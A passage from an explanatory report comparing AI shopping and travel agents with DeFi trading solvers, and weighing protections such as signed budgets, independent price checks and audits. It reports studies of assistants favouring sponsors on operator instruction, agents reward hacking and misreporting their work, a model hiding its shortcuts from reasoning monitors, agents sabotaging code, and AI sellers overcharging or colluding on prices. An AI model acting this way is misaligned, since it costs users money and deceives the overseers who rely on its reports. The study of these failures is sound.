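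In these tests, neither the agent nor its provider gains from the bad choice. The agent is exploited too, like the sandwich bot that lost $7.5 million to counterfeit tokens. A model that resists manipulation would solve this problem, but it would not stop a provider from making its agent favour a sponsor.

### Assistants that favour a sponsor

AI companies have begun to sell advertising. Google extended ads to the AI summaries in its desktop search results in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026). Advertisers can also address agents directly. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures ad-serving MCP servers, which supply agents with tools or data through a common standard. Because an ad can appear beside an unbiased answer, researchers have tested what assistants do when an operator gives them a reason to favour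 a sponsor.

Wu and colleagues found that most of the 23 models they tested would recommend an overpriced sponsored flight, and Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment. The model plays a travel-booking assistant. Its *system prompt*, the operator's instructions that come before the conversation, mentions a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. A user wants to fly to Mumbai and can choose between two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700.

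Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials on average, and two older OpenAI models did so in 53 percent. Rates for individual models ranged from 17 to 81 percent. At the midpoints of the price ranges, the sponsored flight costs about $750 more, so users who always followed the open models' advice would overpay by about $350 per booking on average.

In another test, the user asked to book the cheaper flight by name. The assistants still brought up the sponsored alternative in more than 40 percent of trials, and in about 70 percent of those cases they didn't make clear that it was sponsored.

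The researchers also told the models to promote payday lenders, then had a user describe financial distress. The open models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the OpenAI models in all 200. These counts rely on keywords, so they include a few replies that mentioned the loans unfavourably.

The bias in the flight test nearly disappeared when the user first asked for a neutral table comparing the options. The open models then recommended the sponsored flight only 1 percent of the time, and the OpenAI models never did. But users have to know to ask for the table, and someone who lets an agent book the flight unsupervised may never see it.

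The exact rates are sensitive to how the test is run. In an early version of the test, Maier and colleagues measured a rate of 4.7 percent, although the original results implied about 65 percent. The AI model that judged the replies had run out of space before giving its verdict, and the software recorded those replies as unclear. Results can also change when a company updates a model. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45 percent of the time, while the original study implied about 71 percent.

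### Do real shoppers notice?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied real people, whereas the flight study used invented users. Each of 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose an e-book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five models, chosen at random: Qwen3 235b, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

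| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranks them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first but describes them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and hides that it is doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

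The detection score is an average over all participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Most scored zero. When the chatbot tried to persuade participants without labels, only 22.3 percent reported any bias, but those who did usually identified the right books.

The labels and the warning did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence, but hiding the intent to persuade reduced it by about 20 percentage points. A sponsor that wanted to avoid detection would therefore have to accept fewer sales. All five models produced similar results.

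It is less clear whether the participants ended up worse off. They could exchange their book for $1, and about a third kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. But Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so a sponsored book was as likely to suit a reader as any other. A company with an inferior or overpriced product has more reason to pay for promotion, and its customers could lose more. The $1 offer is also a crude test, since a reader steered from a book worth $1.80 to them to one worth $1.20 would have kept either book.

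After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had faced active persuasion, but hardly changed in the search group.

### Steering through questions

A provider can also influence a recommendation without telling the recommending model who the sponsor is. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, split a simulated shopping assistant into two parts. One asked the user a question, and the other made a recommendation after seeing only the products, the question and the answer.

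Suppose the sponsor's headphones are more comfortable than a rival's, the batteries are equally good, and the rival's headphones are better in another way that matters more to the user. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. The user truthfully answers "comfort", and the second part recommends the sponsor's headphones. In Li's version of this example, the rival's product was worth 0.760 to the user and the sponsor's 0.525, on a scale invented for the experiment.

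Li tested three instructions for the part of the assistant that asked the user a question, each in 40 cases. With a neutral instruction, the assistant recommended the sponsored product 40 percent of the time. Telling it that the platform would benefit from one product, but that it should remain helpful, changed nothing. Explicitly telling it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's raised the figure to 70 percent. That instruction made 12 of the 40 outcomes worse for the user and improved none.

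The mild instruction may have had no effect because only the part that asked questions received it. In the flight experiment, the model that knew about the sponsor also made the recommendation. The two studies used different models too, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

An auditor who checks only the final recommendation could miss this kind of steering. Li had another AI model review 20 of the manipulated conversations. The model judged every recommendation consistent with the user's answer, but it flagged all 20 conversations when it checked whether the question had covered the important trade-off. The first check resembles the one in the $50 million Aave case, where the order passed each comparison with its own bad quote.

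Li removed almost all of the loss by having the assistant ask a further, neutral question whenever the first answer meant there might still be a substantially better choice. But the products all followed one simple pattern and the users were simulated, so the results do not show how often real shops ask loaded questions or how much their customers lose.

The researchers created the conflict of interest in all of these experiments. The experiments show that a provider can turn an assistant against its user with a few lines of instructions, but they cannot measure how many providers do so.

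### Agents that cheat on their tasks

An agent's training can also give it a goal that differs from the user's. Developers train models partly by rewarding output that passes an automatic grader. *Reward hacking* means earning that reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that recognises the grader's test cases and returns the expected answers. A user who delegates similar work could receive a useless program and a report that it passed every test.

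*Why do models task game*, an Alignment Forum post that mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, examines agents that misreport their own work. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning often contains no sign of deception for a supervisor to find. A typical line before a false report is "Let me summarize what I've done." The post leaves open whether the model intends to deceive or follows a habit that happens to produce false reports.

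The post also compares many models and finds that those that cheat more as agents are more likely to invent answers to impossible questions, such as how to use software that doesn't exist. Both problems may come from a general tendency to bluff, or from something else, such as the developer's priorities.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents more serious cases, in which leading models acting as agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Sabotage is the clearer example of acting against a principal, since an agent that assists fraud may be doing what its user wants. Case studies show that such behaviour can occur, but not how common it is.

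The problem may be getting smaller. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Testers have to inspect the work itself to confirm such an improvement, because a model can stop mentioning its shortcuts and still take them.

### When a model learns not to mention its shortcuts

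Google found an example of this in one of its own training runs. That run also put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning, so the model could do better by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

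Suppose the number of hacks rose by 26 percent, as those features did. For every 100 hacks at the start of training, there would be 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention would rise from about 11 to 46. A supervisor who counted only the hacks it mentioned would see a fall from 89 to 80, and one who counted the suspicious words would see an even larger apparent improvement, although the model was cheating more.

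In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports the view that pressure on the model's reasoning caused the silence about hacking in the affected run. That run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

A model's admission that it took a shortcut is therefore useful evidence for a principal, but the lack of an admission is much weaker evidence that the model worked honestly. Even at the start of the run, before training had changed what the model wrote, it failed to mention about one in nine of its hacks.

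Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model, but that nobody knew when Google released it because the test for this did not yet exist.

### Agents that trade or pay

There is much less evidence about AI agents that handle money in decentralized finance. Xia and colleagues write that autonomous agents have begun to trade there. They cite an estimate that blockchain-based AI agents had a combined market value of $8.6 billion in December 2024 and a catalogue of 306 projects that combine AI with blockchains. These figures measure investors' interest and developers' activity, not whether the agents got their users good prices.

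Technical standards for such agents are still immature. Only two of the 13 Ethereum standards that deal directly with AI agents are final, though developers often use a standard while it is still a draft.

One loss, from a misconfigured oracle at the lending service Moonwell, may be linked to AI because the associated code change listed an AI tool as a co-author. Moonwell's official account did not attribute the loss to AI-written code. Even if the tool made the error, that would be a programming mistake, not an agent exploiting its user.

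Bansal and colleagues mention that Google has worked with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, to develop a payment system for shopping agents that relies on cryptographically signed "mandates". A signature can help prove what a user authorised, but an agent may take the first offer, or a sponsor's offer, without exceeding that authorisation.

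## Which findings carry over to delegating goals to AI agents?

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to book a flight and three hotel nights for a conference, sets a budget of $1,500, and lets the agent pay without further approval. The cheapest trip that meets the user's needs costs $1,020, but the agent books one for $1,380, which is $120 under budget. As with the solver that delivered 98.2 units out of 100, the result satisfies the instruction, and the receipt doesn't show that the user could have saved $360.

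Google gave a similar example when it introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), its system of signed "mandates" for shopping agents. As PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes it, a traveller sets a budget and an agent coordinates flights and hotels, but the traveller approves the bookings before paying.

Booking travel is one of the tasks most like a swap, because price matters a lot and many sellers offer close substitutes. A protection that fails for booking travel will probably also fail for harder tasks, such as writing software.

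### What the trip shares with a swap

The budget has to leave some slack because the user doesn't know in advance what will be available. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that all instructions leave such gaps. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee every situation, describe them all without excessive effort, or prove afterwards which one occurred. For example, an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't specify what happens if the peas are rotten. Developers face the same limits when they decide what to reward in training. For a language model, they would have to define the right reward for every possible pair of input and output (*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, 2025).

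Law and custom fill many of the gaps in human contracts, such as the unstated requirement that the peas a buyer orders be edible, but a settlement contract on Ethereum fills none of them. An AI agent could do better, because it may infer that a user who sets a $1,500 budget isn't asking it to spend $1,380 when a cheaper option would do.

But an agent can also infer the wrong thing. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to invented users' profiles or emails and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Across 325,000 trials, eight models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users, even when the request was the same. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average difference was $198 on flights that cost between $91 and $883.

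Wealthier travellers may prefer better seats, so this difference alone doesn't prove harm. But even when users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, while the gap for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 was about $20. No sponsor paid for these recommendations, so this looks like a misreading of the user's goal rather than exploitation, but the user would pay more either way.

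The agent also knows more than the user, who sees one booking out of hundreds of offers. Sometimes the agent cannot see the better offer either. In tests for Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026), ChatGPT at first denied that it could use travel apps the testers had already connected. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers. An agent might therefore make the best booking available to it and still do worse than the user would have done alone.

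Like a swap, the trip passes through several businesses that may earn money from the choice, including the assistant's provider, the booking site and the hotel. One company can fill more than one of these roles. Booking.com, which sells hotel rooms, now has its own AI travel agent, Lola (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*). Google's AI Mode completes hotel bookings with ten partners in the US, but the hotels remain the "merchant of record", the business that formally makes the sale (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*). A guest who disputes the charge would presumably have to deal with the hotel, even if Google's system had steered them there.

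A chain of delegation can also distort the instruction. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes a wealth manager who is the client's agent and the AI system's principal. If the manager records the client's wishes inaccurately, the AI can follow its instructions faithfully and still fail the client.

### Quality is harder to measure than tokens

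The result of a token swap is easier to check than that of a trip booked by an AI agent. A swap produces an amount of one token, settles in a single transaction and leaves a public record. A trip also differs in departure times, refund terms and hotel noise, not only in price. The user may learn that the fare was non-refundable only weeks later, when the conference they are traveling to is moved. The record of the agent's search usually stays with the companies involved.

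Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why partial measurement causes trouble. Suppose a worker spends effort t₁ on something the employer can measure and t₂ on something it cannot. Leaving out base pay and risk, the worker's payoff is

a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the rates of pay and C is the cost of the total effort. An extra hour is equally tiring on either task, so the worker puts it into the one that pays more. The employer cannot pay for what it cannot measure, which makes a₂ zero, and any bonus for t₁ then draws effort away from t₂. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus even when the employer has a good measure of one part of the job.

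This explains why CoW received inflated quotes when it paid for winning ones. A travel agent rewarded for coming in under budget would likewise tend to book 5 a.m. departures and rooms beside the motorway. AI agents don't earn wages or get tired, so the theory applies to them only by analogy. The closest equivalent to wages is training, in which developers reward what a grader can score.

### When the agent also decides what the user needs

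A solver doesn't advise the user on which token to buy, but an AI travel agent may recommend a refundable fare or a hotel closer to the venue. The user may never learn whether the extra cost was necessary. Economists call such services *credence goods*. Car repair is a familiar example, because the mechanic who finds the fault also charges for fixing it.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated such a market with GPT-5.1 agents. Each of four customers was equally likely to have a large or a small problem, and four sellers could tell which. One treatment cost the seller $2 and fixed only small problems, and the other cost $6 and fixed both. A customer gained $10 if the treatment worked.

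Without rules, a selfish seller earns the most by giving everyone the $2 treatment and charging for the $6 one. In theory, competition pushes the price down to $3, but customers with large problems still don't get them solved. The total gain is $12 per round, compared with $24 if every seller were honest.

In the simulations, prices fell over 16 rounds and nearly all customers took part. But sellers with no stated objective, and those told to maximise their own payoff, planned to cheat most of the time. When the rules made sellers liable for solving the customer's problem, they could no longer under-treat, but these two groups still overcharged.

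Reputation had mixed effects. Letting customers recognise individual sellers raised the customers' total earnings from $103 to $184 when the sellers had no stated objective, but lowered them from $160 to $55 when the sellers were selfish. The customers kept returning to cheap sellers that had cheated them instead of acting on the sellers' past conduct.

### Does an AI agent want the money?

A solver is a firm that keeps whatever it doesn't pass on to the user, while an AI agent has no stake of its own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that human agents come with their own interests, but an AI system's designer chooses its goal. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison with DeFi, since a developer might be able to build an AI agent that doesn't try to keep the user's money.

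Erlei and Meub's results support this view. When they told sellers to maximise the joint payoff of seller and customer, most of the cheating stopped. They also cite an earlier experiment in which honest human sellers won business from selfish ones by handing their decisions to an AI agent with a published objective. A solver could also publish a promise, but customers could not check that its staff would keep it.

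However, the provider, usually a firm, chooses the instructions. The generous sellers in the simulation charged so little that they lost an average of $60 over the 16 rounds, so few businesses would want to copy them. A provider that earns commissions has much the same incentive as a solver, and the flight experiments in the previous section showed how easily instructions can make an assistant favour a sponsor.

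Training can also give an agent aims that nobody chose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if it pursues a reward that differs from what people intended, because it may then increase that reward at their expense. Hadfield and Koh add in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that current systems are too opaque for anyone to be sure what they are optimising.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) disputes some people's expectation that better technology will solve this by making AI agents fully observable. It argues that monitoring takes resources, and that seeing a model's internal states doesn't guarantee that anyone can work out its intentions.

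A more practical advantage is that AI agents can be tested repeatedly. An auditor can give the same agent the same request a hundred times, with and without a sponsor, but nobody can make a solver redo a past trade without its profit motive. Priyanshu and colleagues used this approach, varying the users' wealth while keeping the request the same.

### Which protections would work for the trip?

Most of the protections in DeFi have at least a possible counterpart, but each depends on a condition that the trip may not meet.

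| Protection in DeFi | Counterpart for the trip | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Limit price | Signed budget with an expiry date | The budget is close to a fair price |
| Independent benchmark | A second search by someone with no stake | It compares trips that meet the same needs |
| Competing bids | Several agents propose a trip | They search independently and don't keep prices high |
| Deposit | The provider could post one | It belongs to whoever profits, and someone detects the harm |
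| Adviser separate from executor | One agent sets requirements, another buys | The adviser earns nothing from the sale |
| Public record | Signed receipts, held privately | An auditor can also see rejected offers and payments |

### A budget the agent cannot exceed

AP2 offers a close equivalent of the limit price. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, the user can sign a set of constraints in advance and leave the agent to complete the purchase. Ordinary software, not a language model, must display the constraints to the user and check the purchase against them. The permission should expire as soon as the task allows.

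This division of labour is sensible because a fixed rule is much easier to check than a language model. Xia and colleagues note that developers can formally verify a rule-based bot, but that current methods cannot formally verify a model with 13 billion parameters.

The budget would block a $1,600 trip but allow the $1,380 one. The $1,380 trip also passes the checks listed by Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group to which Google has contributed AP2. He says such systems should establish what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds.

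A tighter limit helps more. When Priyanshu and colleagues capped the price at that of the cheapest quarter of the options, the gap between wealthy and poorer users nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, partly because the cap left few expensive options to recommend. To set such a cap, the user also has to know what the cheapest quarter costs. Under AP2, the agent drafts the terms that the user signs, so the agent could propose the $1,500 itself. Similarly, the $50 million Aave order failed because its limit came from a bad quote.

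Users can also withhold information. A solver has to read an order to fill it, but an AI agent booking a flight doesn't need to know how rich its user is. In the models compared, blocking financial details reduced the flight gap from $92–$198 to $17 or less. Blocking only employment details increased GPT-5.5's gap on insurance by 40 percent, probably because the model relied more on the financial details that remained. Withholding works only if it covers everything the agent could use to infer the user's wealth, including old emails.

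### An independent price to compare with

If someone with no stake in the booking had searched at the same moment, the user would have learned about the $1,020 trip. The search must be done quickly because fares change, and it must compare similar tickets. For example, a non-refundable fare with two connections is not a fair benchmark for a direct, refundable one.

AP2 lets developers add new kinds of constraint, as long as they define a procedure for testing each one. For a rule such as "no more than 5 percent above the cheapest equivalent trip", someone would have to define "equivalent" and supply the cheapest price. CoW's official benchmark missed a better route even between tokens, which are much easier to compare than hotels.

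### Rival agents may think alike

The user could ask ten agents for proposals and take the best. This helps less if all ten run on the same model and overlook the same booking site. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often copies of a model made the same forecasting errors. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of r, the group is worth about

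n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With r at 0.68, ten copies were worth only 1.4. Forecasting differs from booking travel, but the same problem could arise when one copy of a model checks another's work.

Models from different companies may not be much more independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because the study measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any insight or mistake.

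Agents that bid against one another repeatedly might also learn to keep prices high. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four AI sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. When all four used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79 percent of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini 72 percent and DeepSeek 24 percent. GPT sellers captured none because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level.

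Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences between agents generally weakened collusion, though pairing a large model with a small one could strengthen it. Lee used each company's cheapest model with little or no reasoning, so stronger models may behave differently.

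How a company deploys the agents also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they saw rivals' past prices and chose a new price every round. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only occasionally moved towards competitive prices. The set-ups differed in several ways, so hiding rivals' prices may not fully explain the difference, but the result gives some support to sealed bids like those CoW adopted in 2026.

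Even intense price competition among agents protects users only on the terms they can specify and check. In the credence-goods market, the cheapest seller often left the problem unsolved.

### Who would post the deposit?

Suppose the provider earned a $40 commission by choosing the $1,380 trip. If users noticed such steering only 1 percent of the time, deterring it would require a penalty above $4,000 per detected case, which is more than the price of the trip.

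A provider that steers many customers in the same way is easier to catch. Suppose it gains $4 million from 100,000 such bookings. If an audit has a 50 percent chance of finding the pattern, the penalty must exceed $8 million, or $80 per booking, for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. Deposits are therefore more promising against systematic steering by a large provider than against a single bad booking.

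The deposit must come from the company that profits, because the agent may have no money or lasting identity. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) points out that a developer can copy an agent's skills without copying its account or contractual history. In a simulation of 64 route-planning tasks, one set of rules treated each copy as a new supplier with its own account. Under another, temporary executors without accounts did the work, and the owners of the software collected the payments. The agents took the same routes in the same time under both sets of rules, so a log of their actions would not show who owed the user a refund. Every task succeeded, so the simulation did not test how well either arrangement handles failures.

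A fine also cannot deter the agent directly, but it gives the provider a reason to refuse commissions, test the agent and correct its training. Making the provider cover losses could encourage more care even where nobody meant to cheat, as with the security failures at Barter and GlueX.

### An adviser with nothing to sell

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. For the trip, one agent could help the user decide what matters, such as a refundable fare and a quiet room, and write the requirements. Other agents could then compete to meet those requirements at the lowest price. The agent that buys the trip can have strong incentives because its result is measurable, but it is better to pay the agent that advises the user a flat fee.

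Because the adviser's advice is hard to judge, the user needs another way to control the adviser. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that restrictions can replace incentives in such jobs. They suggest, for example, that employers should limit outside work most strictly when the main work is hard to measure. A ban on commissions would apply this idea to a travel adviser.

Even when the software is separate, a platform can steer the result through the instructions it gives to the part that asks the questions, as Li's shopping experiment showed.

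### Auditing the whole chain

AP2's signed mandates and receipts can prove what the user authorised and what the agent bought. They don't record the offers the agent rejected or the commissions companies paid one another. One company may also perform several or all of the protocol's roles, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many independent parties checked the purchase.

An auditor would need the search results, the operator's instructions and the payments along the chain to find the missing $360. Bichler and colleagues conclude that examining an agent's prompt and model is not enough, because their pricing results also depended on deployment. A test of the travel agent should therefore give it the same tools, memory and connected apps as a customer's agent. Outsiders could gather much of the evidence on a blockchain without permission, but for the travel agent they would need the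 provider to cooperate or a regulator to compel it to.

Checking also costs money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) divides the costs of delegation in a standard way, into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees, and the loss that remains despite both. Giving an agent more freedom reduces the monitoring cost and raises the remaining loss. A user might reasonably spend ten minutes checking a $1,380 trip but not a $15 taxi ride. If the agent overcharged by $2 on every ride, only someone who examined thousands of rides together would have much reason to look.
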